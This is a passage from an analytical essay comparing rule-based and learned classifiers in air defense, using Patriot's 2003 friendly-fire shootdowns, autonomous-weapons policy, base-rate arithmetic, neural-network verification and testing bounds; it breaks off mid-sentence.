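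The Army did start out cautiously. Its first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Then came the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the human side of automation, and got nowhere with it. Over the following years the Army assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the old paper had predicted everything that happened. (Hawley is the source for this compliment, but the Army's choices were real enough.)

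In Hawley's account, the classifier's errors led to deaths because of how the Army used it. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated system, whatever the manual specifies, and suspects that technology may be the easiest part of the problem to fix.

The Defense Science Board's recommendations are consistent with this view. The board wanted the military to repair Mode 4 IFF, give batteries a better picture of the airspace, and give operators more control over Patriot, with displays, software and training to support that control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the board's warning that future wars, with missiles and aircraft attacking together, would require "more operator oversight and control of major system actions". The military could follow this advice with either rule-based or learned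 classifiers.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow describes two properties that make a technology dangerous, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that components affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow calls the result a "normal" accident because it follows from the system's structure and doesn't require any part to be especially bad.

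Perrow also warns that safety devices add components and therefore new ways for a system to fail. For example, in the F/A-18 shootdown, the launchers were kept on standby as a safeguard, but this meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. A better classifier would remove only one source of failure from such a system.

Perrow sees no easy organizational solution either. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and it is hard to have both. The Army faced this problem in 2003. A battery that could act in self-defense shot down the Tornado. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. That prevented further false positives, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission.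 Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, would rather have commanders use "tactical patience". As Brookings describes his idea, they accept that an enemy may destroy an unmanned machine, and use the extra time to check whether the threat exists. This works best when nobody is near the machine, because a crew that waits, such as a Patriot crew checking whether an anti-radiation missile is real, risks its own life.

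The claim that the classifier matters less than all this has two difficulties. The first is that the classifier's label can determine whether a human decides to engage. After 2003, the Army required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually. But according to its manual, as Brookings reports, crews may still engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. The requirement for a human decision therefore depends on Patriot's label, and may not protect a jet mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado was.

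The other difficulty, which Hawley raises, is that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening in the one minute when it errs. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and is no longer sure what training would be adequate. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels, but it had not made the training much longer. If even good training would leave crews poor supervisors, the quality of the label matters more than it does on this view.

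### What current policy requires

US policy favors neither rules nor learned classifiers. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for testing to show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" against enemies who adapt. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface readily. The directive thus treats predictability as something developers demonstrate by testing, as people who favor measurement would want. It exempts from its special senior-level review some operator-supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks, which is roughly Patriot's role.

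A separate Pentagon principle from 2020, "traceability", comes closer to what supporters of rules want. According to Brookings, it requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including data and methods that others can audit. The word "appropriate" is vague, and Hawley's experience is a reason not to expect too much from such wording. For about 20 years, air-defense systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and which could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

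A group of government experts adopted the latest UN text, a report, by consensus in Geneva on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The definition does not depend on how the classifier works, so Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify. Aurel Sari, who wrote the article, points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the combination that makes up "the weapon" can change from one engagement to the next. A system's behavior is hard to predict when nobody can list its parts beforehand.

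According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph of the draft before the experts' final session prohibited the use of autonomous weapons where users couldn't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Another required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

Delegates then argued over how much predictability was enough, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and wanted to drop "traceable" in favor of "explainable". Ukraine thought predictability and reliability were common sense, since any responsible user would want both.

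Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, later summarized what it had adopted. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement without being able to interpret a weapon's classifier. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, so the draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording. The report is a basis for further talks and is not binding. Russia joined the consensus but still saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

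### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. A person may think that a killing nobody can explain is worse than one that somebody can, even if the two classifiers kill equally often, and no measurement will settle that. But the three views also make different bets about facts:

- How many of the objects that a battery tracks are real threats, and how many false alarms does a given error rate therefore produce? A classifier that looks excellent on a balanced test set may be intolerable in a sky full of friends.
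- Can engineers work out before a war where a classifier will fail, and put a limit on how badly? Supporters of rules think that reading the criteria makes this possible. The Tornado is an awkward case for them.
- How much accuracy do learned classifiers lose when conditions change, and how much do rules lose in the same conditions? ARI expects the losses to be large and erratic for learned systems. A fair comparison needs both numbers.
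- Does a learned classifier become less confident when it is likely to be wrong? If it does, it can pass doubtful tracks to a person. ARI thinks that neither the software nor its operators can reliably flag these errors in time.
- After a failure, can investigators find the cause, and can engineers correct it without creating new errors elsewhere?
- Do operators learn when to distrust a classifier, and does it help them if they can read its criteria? Hawley's pessimism about human supervision would apply to both kinds.
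- How many wrongful engagements would better IFF, training and control over firing prevent if the classifier stayed exactly as it was?

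## Rare threats, frequent friends and the cost of a false alarm

In 30 days of war in Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or nearly 1,400 a day. The Defense Science Board rounded this to a ratio of 4,000 friends to 1 enemy. When threats are that rare, a classifier can be right about almost every object even if most of its missile reports are false. This applies to both written criteria and neural networks.

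### How often an alarm is real

Suppose a classifier labels each sortie and each missile once. It recognizes 99 percent of missiles and mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000. (Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, so 99 percent is a reasonable assumption, though nine cases can't establish it.) On average, the classifier recognizes 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 missiles and raises 0.001 × 41,000 = 41 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

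8.91 / (8.91 + 41) ≈ 0.18.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which in general form gives

P(threat | alarm) = d·π / (d·π + a·(1 − π)).

Here π is the base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats, which is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02 percent. The detection rate d is the share of threats that the classifier recognizes, and the false-positive rate a is the share of friendly flights that it mislabels.

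The classifier in this example labels 99.9 percent of objects correctly, yet more than four in five of its alarms are false. Better detection would hardly help, since a classifier that never missed a missile would still give alarms that were real only 18 percent of the time. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| Friendly flights mislabelled | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
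|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. The other nine of the eleven engagements that the Defense Science Board describes, or 82 percent, were of real missiles. But crews also saw spurious missiles that they didn't fire at, so the proportion of alarms that were false must have been higher than the proportion of shots that were mistaken.

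The calculation also overstates the reliability of the classification that led to the Tornado's loss. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, but all nine missiles were ballistic, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war to launch an anti-radiation missile. Suppose intelligence officers had put the chance of Iraq firing a single anti-radiation missile in the whole war at 1 in 100. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an anti-radiation alarm would have had only about a 2 percent chance of being real.

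### Many radars watching the same aircraft

Counting each sortie once understates the number of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft. The coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. If every unit had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been about 2.46 million such chances. Many flights never came near most of the radars, which lowers the total, but a radar measures the same track repeatedly, which raises it. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions and concluded that even very improbable failures could lead to shootdowns.

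If all 60 units observed every flight, and each had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of mislabelling it, they would raise about 25 false alarms. The chance that an alarm was real would fall from 96 percent to 27 percent, even if the extra observations caught every missile. Getting back to 96 percent would require a false-positive rate of roughly one in 6 million observations, and engineers would need an enormous number of test cases to demonstrate that rate.

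In practice the errors aren't independent, since several batteries may misclassify the same awkward flight. That reduces the number of different aircraft at risk, but it also makes a second battery's report less informative. When the classifier that mislabels one friend in 1,000 raises an alarm, the chance of a real missile is 18 percent. If a second battery with the same error rates also reports a missile, that chance rises to 99.5 percent if the two batteries' errors are independent, but stays at 18 percent if they always make the same mistakes.

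A jet with a dead transponder cannot answer any battery that queries it, so batteries will tend to make the same mistake about it. The matching reports that reassured operators before the F/A-18 shootdown may also have shared a source of error.

### How sure a crew should be before it fires

An 18 percent chance of a real missile may still be enough to justify firing. It depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the track is a threat, C_FP the cost of shooting down a friend (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of letting a real threat through (a false negative). If correct decisions cost nothing, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and holding fire has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Firing is the cheaper choice when

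p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, works through decisions of this kind, in which one error carries a larger penalty than the other. Here are some invented costs for air defense, counted in lives:

| Situation | C_FP | C_FN | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible ballistic missile heading for a city | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
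| Possible missile heading for the crew | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Routine surveillance, with other defenses behind | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Possible airliner heading for the crew | 200 | 10 | 95% |

The probability required to fire is very low for the city because a missed missile would be so deadly. The coalition had a similar worry in 2003, when it wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude because it feared they carried chemical warheads. In routine surveillance, a second battery can engage the track later if it turns out to be hostile, so a miss does little harm and the crew should be nearly certain before it fires.

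In self-defense, an alarm that is real 18 percent of the time is just above the 17 percent threshold for firing. A crew that accepted that threshold would be right to fire, even though in more than four out of five such cases the target would be friendly. Over 41,000 sorties, it would fire at about 41 friendly aircraft. Following the rule consistently doesn't make that result acceptable. A commander should look for a better classifier or keep friendly aircraft away from the battery, because changing the threshold can't help much.

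The self-defense threshold also depends heavily on how dangerous the missile is. When the American F-16 fired on the Patriot battery, its missile knocked out the radar but hurt no one. If that is the usual outcome, and losing the radar is as bad as losing one life, the threshold rises from 17 percent to 67 percent. A crew can't be expected to redo this calculation in the minute before impact, so commanders have to set the threshold in advance through the rules of engagement.

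The formula allows only two choices, but a crew can often wait, and waiting might have saved the Tornado. Waiting makes sense if evidence that could change the decision is likely to arrive in the next few seconds, while there is still time to fire. The costs in the table also leave out how repeated false alarms change the way operators respond to later alarms.

### Correcting a learned classifier's confidence

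Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of friends and threats, because a realistic sample would contain almost no threats to learn from. The classifier then calculates probabilities as if half of all objects were threats. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that a classifier's probabilities depend on the class proportions in its training data, so they are no longer valid where the proportions differ.

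Engineers can correct this without retraining. If s is the classifier's stated probability of a threat, π_train the share of threats in training and π_use the share in the field, the corrected probability is

p = s·(π_use / π_train) / [ s·(π_use / π_train) + (1 − s)·((1 − π_use) / (1 − π_train)) ].

Suppose the classifier is 99 percent confident that a track is a missile. With π_train = 0.5 and π_use = 0.00022, the first term is 0.99 × 0.00044, or about 0.00044, and the second is 0.01 × 2, or about 0.02. The corrected probability is the first term divided by the sum of the two, 0.00044 / 0.0204, or about 2 percent.

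The same result is easier to see in odds. If missiles and friendly flights were equally common, a confidence of 99 percent would mean odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a missile. But there were about 4,556 friendly flights for every missile, so the actual odds are 99 to 4,556.

An engineer who skipped the correction and fired on any score above 50 percent would fire on tracks with a 0.02 percent chance of being missiles. By the cost rule, that makes sense only if missing a missile is about 4,556 times as bad as shooting down a friend. The software could end up using this ratio without anyone having argued for it or even noticed it.

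With the invented costs, the right cut-off for the uncorrected score is about 99.89 percent for self-defense and about 99.999 percent for routine surveillance. Engineers could get the same effect by changing the mix of examples before training, which a theorem in Elkan's paper covers. For self-defense, they would use about 911 friendly flights for each missile and keep the cut-off at 50 percent. If they keep the balanced mix, the decision depends on distinguishing scores very close to 100 percent, where a small calibration error can change the odds greatly.

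The correction assumes pure label shift, meaning that only the proportions of missiles and friendly aircraft change. If friendly transponders start failing more often, friendly aircraft also look different, and the correction will give a precise but wrong answer.

The correction also needs a value for π_use, which nobody knows before the war. An algorithm by Saerens and colleagues estimates it from unlabelled data. The algorithm corrects all the scores using a guess at the share of threats, averages the corrected scores to get a new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This is sensible when both classes are common, but with nine threats among 41,000 flights, slightly overestimating the threat probability of ordinary jets could add more to the average than all the real missiles do.

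The average base rate over a whole war may be the wrong one to use. If a battery has ten tracks on its screen and headquarters warns that one of them is a missile, the base rate becomes 1 in 10. The same 99 percent score from the balanced classifier then corrects to 92 percent instead of 2 percent. This outside warning matters more than any likely improvement to the radar or the classifier.

This is one reason to take communications as seriously as the classifier. The Tornado battery largely lacked them. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe return corridors, which are fixed routes for friendly aircraft flying home. A track inside such a corridor is much more likely to be friendly, at least until the enemy learns the corridor's location.

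### The base rate behind a written rule

Like a learned classifier, a written rule has a detection rate and a false-positive rate, even if nobody has measured them. Broad criteria, like those the RAF board criticized, catch more kinds of missile, but more friendly aircraft also meet them. Whether broad criteria are better depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft will be in the sky.

Suppose a broad rule catches 99 percent of missiles and mislabels one friend in 1,000, while a narrow rule catches 90 percent and mislabels one friend in 100,000. (These rates are invented, since Patriot's are not public.) With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the narrow rule misses 0.81 more missiles on average and raises about 40.6 fewer false alarms. Of the narrow rule's alarms, 95 percent are for real missiles, compared with 18 percent of the broad rule's. The broad rule is the better choice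 only if missing a missile is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

If the sky held nine missiles and only 100 friendly flights, the broad rule would raise 0.1 false alarms on average, and most people would prefer it. An engineer who chooses the broad rule is therefore making an assumption about the base rate, knowingly or not. Patriot inherited logic that Safeguard's designers built for the edge of space, where broad criteria do little harm.

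The rule outputs only the word "missile", with no probability. This makes the mistake harder to notice than a stated confidence of 99 percent, which a statistician might question. The same arithmetic still applies, and anyone who knows the rule's two error rates can work out how often its alarms will be real. Readable criteria help here only if somebody counts how many friendly flights satisfy them.

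Treating a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat has the same weakness. If missiles never reply and friendly aircraft reply 99 percent of the time, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile rather than a friend by 100. If friendly aircraft reply half the time, silence only doubles those odds. A crew that assumes the first rate when the second is true will overestimate the odds by a factor of 50. Mode 4's poor record in exercises was a good reason to give silence less weight.

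### Friendly aircraft shot down since 2024

Three later incidents show similar problems outside Patriot. Investigators have not publicly attributed any of them to a learned classifier. There are also no public counts of alarms and friendly flights from which to calculate a false-positive rate.

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The ship's crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had fired at the carrier's group that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

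Watchstanders in the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, Air Force Times reports. This meant that almost anything still flying toward the ships had to be a threat. They had in effect set the base rate of threats close to 100 percent, and no classifier can correct for that if people can override its label. The system had tagged the two jets as "unknown", which should have left room for doubt.

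The crew also thought that IFF and Link 16, the data link on which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working, but both had been failing for weeks. TWZ adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. A navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

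The summary of causes in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions too little joint training, weak backup for decision-makers on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but leaves out the faulty equipment. The investigators held the captain responsible because they thought the information available on the ship should have been enough to prevent the shot. But they also thought that people at several levels could have prevented it, which is hard to reconcile with blaming one person's judgment.

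In March 2026, during the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM attributed the incident to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which many people took to mean a ground battery. Two days later, according to TWZ (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. TWZ could not independently confirm the report.

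Video of the engagement supports that account. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, concludes that the fighter was close enough for its pilot to see the F-15Es. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a single accidental launch was conceivable but three were not. If the pilot did identify the jets by eye, the case offers little evidence about automated classification, but it does show that human classification isn't necessarily better.

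Hostile aircraft were a real possibility over the Gulf that week, unlike in Iraq in 2003. Qatar shot down two Iranian strike aircraft heading for an air base. That might explain why the Kuwaiti pilot was ready to believe that the F-15Es were Iranian, but it doesn't explain why IFF failed to correct the mistake. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) raises the same question. As of October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three losses as friendly fire without giving a cause.

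On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected and survived. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) cites people familiar with the incident, who said another F-16 had probably shot it down while both were defending ships and American forces against Iranian missiles and drones. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

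Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term could cover a pilot who mistook the F-16 for an Iranian drone, or one who fired at a real drone with a missile that then homed on the F-16. Only the first would be a misidentification. Central Command's full investigation is still under way.

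## Whether failures can be foreseen and bounded before use

The base-rate calculations used invented error rates, but an army about to field a classifier needs real ones. Its engineers can try to predict which friendly aircraft the classifier will mislabel by examining how it works, or they can run it on test cases and count the errors. Supporters of written rules rely mainly on the first method, which can work well but requires more than reading the code.

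### Which friendly aircraft a rule will catch

The invented rule for anti-radiation missiles classifies a track as a missile if it is faster than 250 meters per second, is within 10° of the line to the radar, descends at more than 5°, and has no valid IFF reply. If friendly flight procedures allow a track that meets the first three conditions, a pilot whose transponder has failed can follow the procedures exactly and still be classified as a missile.

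Suppose that jets returning to a base may fly at 200 to 280 meters per second and descend at 3° to 8°. (These figures are invented too.) The two sets then overlap at speeds between 250 and 280 and at descent angles between 5° and 8°. Whether a jet also meets the heading condition depends on where the battery stands. If the battery is b kilometers to the side of the approach path, and the jet has x kilometers to fly before it draws level with the battery, the angle between its heading and the line to the radar is arctan(b/x). That is below 10° when

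x > b / tan 10° ≈ 5.7·b.

With the battery 2 kilometers from the path, every returning jet meets the heading condition until it is about 11 kilometers away.

The same figures give a rough error rate. If speeds and descent angles are spread evenly and independently over the permitted ranges, 30/80 × 3/5, or 22.5 percent, of returning jets are fast and steep enough to meet the rule's thresholds. If one jet in 100 fails to answer the IFF query, the rule mislabels about one returning jet in 444. At that rate, a battery using the rule would have raised about 92 false alarms if all 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 had returned past it.

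Raising the descent threshold to 8° would remove the overlap between A and F, so the rule could not label a jet that follows the procedure as a missile, even if the jet's transponder failed. However, the rule would then miss missiles descending at between 5° and 8°. An engineer can work all this out by hand before anyone flies. Anyone who had both Patriot's criteria and the coalition's return procedures in early 2003 could presumably have made the same comparison, and the shooting down of the Tornado suggests they would have found an overlap.

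This is a real advantage, but a small learned classifier shares it. Within the return procedure, the four-weight score is highest for a silent jet flying straight at the radar at the greatest permitted speed and descent angle. With speed in hundreds of meters per second and angles in tens of degrees, its weighted sum is

z = −6 + 1.0·2.8 − 1.5·0 + 2.0·0.8 − 4.0·0 = −1.6.

That gives a score of 0.17, well below the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier can't mislabel any jet that follows the procedure. With these invented numbers, the learned classifier passes the check and the original rule fails it, but other numbers could reverse the result. The calculation is easy in both cases because there are only four inputs and a pilot would understand each one.

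### Where the comparison breaks down

A real system has many more conditions, and they affect one another. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Rules that depend on a track's history are even harder to check, because the same current measurements can produce different labels.

Suppose engineers add a second rule that keeps the label "missile" once the software has assigned it, so that the symbol on the crew's screen doesn't flicker. Both rules look sensible. Now take a silent jet that meets the speed and heading conditions but descends steadily at 4°, safely below the original 5° threshold. If the radar's measurements of descent angle have a random error with a standard deviation of 1°, each one has about a 16 percent chance of coming out above 5°. After ten independent measurements, the chance that the jet has been labelled a missile is

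1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Someone who compared the original rule with the flight procedure would have concluded that this jet was safe.

The underlying difficulty is that a rule applies to measurements, while a flight procedure describes what aircraft actually do. Let A be the region the rule labels as a threat and F the region that flight procedures allow. If an aircraft's true state is x and the measurement error is e, the rule can mislabel any aircraft for which x + e falls inside A. Engineers can allow for small errors by keeping a margin between A and F. But if interference can create a track with the speed and altitude of a ballistic missile, no sensible margin is wide enough to prevent errors like the false track before the F/A-18 shootdown.

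### What people foresaw about Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, so its rules had met changed conditions long before 2003. According to Hawley, Patriot included the mode because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War situations. This was distribution shift in a rule-based system, since the rules carried over from Safeguard had to tell apart different objects.

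Between the late 1970s and Patriot's first deployment in January 1984, Hawley worked on studies that found the system's engagement logic too brittle for automatic mode to be used against conventional aircraft. During the 1991 Gulf War, anecdotal reports described close calls between Patriot units in automatic mode and friendly aircraft. Hawley's 1992 paper, which impressed an Army investigator after the shootdowns, applied existing research on people and automation to air defense.

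It is hard to judge how much the paper foresaw, because the 1992 version went unpublished and the Army Research Laboratory published a version only in 2005. The warnings Hawley draws from the published version are about operators, who come to trust a machine that is usually right and are slow to take over when it is wrong. A reader would learn that crews were likely to accept a wrong label, but not which aircraft the machine would mislabel.

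More specific warnings came from the operational tests in which Patriot had already misclassified tracks. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for such errors but never checked this assumption in a test, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system. (Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, far below the minute that other accounts give. If that is right, the assumption was even worse than it looks.)

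After the war, tests continued to show a risk of friendly fire. The Army wrote new Patriot software partly to correct the deficiencies of 2003, but when soldiers tested it, Hawley saw shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and conditions likely to cause them, far too often. A decade later, Hawley still reported such incidents in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

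Hawley thinks human-factors specialists are very good at predicting what kinds of error a system will produce, but very bad at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be. Patriot fits that description. The Army had good reason to expect that the system would sometimes label friendly aircraft as missiles and that crews would believe it, but no comparable basis for expecting two shootdowns rather than none or ten. The number depended on how the Army used the system. The Army used it with many friendly aircraft in the air, IFF that often failed, and crews under orders to trust the system.

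This evidence supports rules less than one might expect. Patriot's criteria were readable, and somebody could have found the Tornado's problem by reading them, but in Hawley's account the warnings came from tests and general research on automation, which would also have been available for a neural network.

### Proving things about a neural network

Engineers can also prove statements about some neural networks, a practice called formal verification. They specify a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have there. A program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample, an input for which it fails. Unlike a test, a proof covers all the inputs in the region, including those nobody thought to try.

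For example, suppose a network has an input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and an output y = h₁ + h₂. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. But the neurons can't both be positive at once. If the program splits the input range at zero, h₂ is 0 on the right side and h₁ is 0 on the left, so y is at most 1 on both sides and the property holds.

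Leading verification programs use refined versions of the same two steps, bounding the outputs and splitting the region where the bounds are too loose. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. In practice, most neurons can't switch between on and off within a given region, so the program needs far fewer splits.

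The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers built 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to choose its turn advisories. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and gives five outputs, one for each possible advisory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to verify them. Such a property might require that a distant, much slower aircraft never triggers a sharp turn. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

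Verification has improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual contest between verification programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu set, each within the limit of 116 seconds. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, giving engineers a specific failure to examine before anyone used the network. Programs can also check every possible state of a small system. Three programs solved all 12 problems in a set of control tasks with two to six state variables, where the region to be checked was the entire state space.

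A classifier that used only speed, heading, descent and IFF would pose a verification problem of similar size. Engineers could try to prove that it never labels a track with a valid IFF reply as a missile, or that it never mislabels a jet inside a return corridor. Such a proof would give a learned classifier the kind of hard limit that people usually associate with rules.

Image classifiers are much harder to verify. Most image problems in the contest concern only whether small changes to one picture can alter its label. The winning program proved all 18 properties for a network with 138 million parameters, but each proof covered only one picture and its near copies. On a set of 45 traffic-sign problems, it found 36 counterexamples, and no program proved any property. It solved 38 of 60 problems from networks trained to be provably stable.

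Training for provability also seems to reduce accuracy. One of those networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, classified 83.5 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, and the organizers could prove it both correct and stable on 66.0 percent. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8 levels, the corresponding figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. An air-defense commander would not want to give up that much accuracy for guarantees.

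The verification programs make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 in the contest, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so only once in more than 3,000 problems, but the organizers want programs to eventually produce proofs that others can check.

### Describing a friendly aircraft to a computer

Verification starts with specifying a region of inputs. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because "far away" and "much slower" are ranges of numbers that the network receives directly. It is harder for a classifier that receives radar images or range profiles, because "friendly aircraft" doesn't correspond to a range of input values.

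An engineer might start with one recorded range profile of a Tornado and let each value vary by a few percent. This covers some sensor noise, but it may not cover the same Tornado after a slight turn. In the earlier example of a fighter's wingtips, a turn of 0.00075 radians was enough to change the profile. Covering a full circle in steps of that size takes 2π / 0.00075, or about 8,400 profiles, for one aircraft seen at one elevation. Different fuel tanks or weapons would also change the profiles, as would interference from another radar.

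The same problem occurs with cameras. One set of 100 problems in the contest reported by Ladner and colleagues concerns tiny movements of a robot's camera, for example a hundredth of a millimeter or 0.00025 of a degree. The best programs solved 99 of the problems, but proofs on that scale give little assurance about a robot that walks across a room.

A second network can also describe the region to be checked. In a set of problems called "real-world distribution shifts", a generative model produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verification program checks whether a classifier reads all of them correctly. Six programs solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in eight. For radar, engineers could try the same with a simulator that turns an aircraft's type, angle and load into a signature. A proof would then cover every signature the simulator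 can produce. If the real aircraft produced a different signature, the proof wouldn't apply, and this might go unnoticed.

Faster computers won't make it possible to verify that a network never mislabels a friendly aircraft. The proof would need a complete description of every signature that a friendly aircraft can produce and no enemy can, and that description would itself be a perfect classifier. People train networks on radar signatures because they can't write that description down. They can still verify narrower statements, some of which are valuable.

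### How much testing can establish

When engineers can't prove a property, they count errors in a test. Suppose a classifier gets through n independent trials without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

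The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of 3,000 friendly flights without a false positive therefore supports a claim of at most one false positive in 1,000. A claim of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 such flights. If 60 radars watched every flight, the required rate might be one in 6 million, which would take 18 million flights to show. Even if a classifier had labelled all 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 correctly, that would have shown only that its false-positive rate was below about one in 13,700.

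The approximation is rough for small samples, but engineers can solve the equation exactly. Patriot succeeded in all nine of its engagements against ballistic missiles in 2003, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 28 percent.

This arithmetic is the same for a rule and a network, and it depends on two assumptions that are easy to break. The first is that the trials are independent. If 300,000 trials are really 300 flights measured 1,000 times each, the effective number may be closer to 300, which supports only a 1 percent bound. The second is that the trials come from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. Suppose 300,000 trials without an error cover the conditions behind 95 percent of wartime tracks. The classifier could still misclassify all of the remaining 5 percent, and its overall error rate would then be about 5,000 times the bound the test seemed to establish.

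### From tested conditions to new ones

Statisticians have tried to extend a measured error rate to conditions that nobody tested. The standard result comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents it, the bound for a classifier h that sorts objects into two classes is

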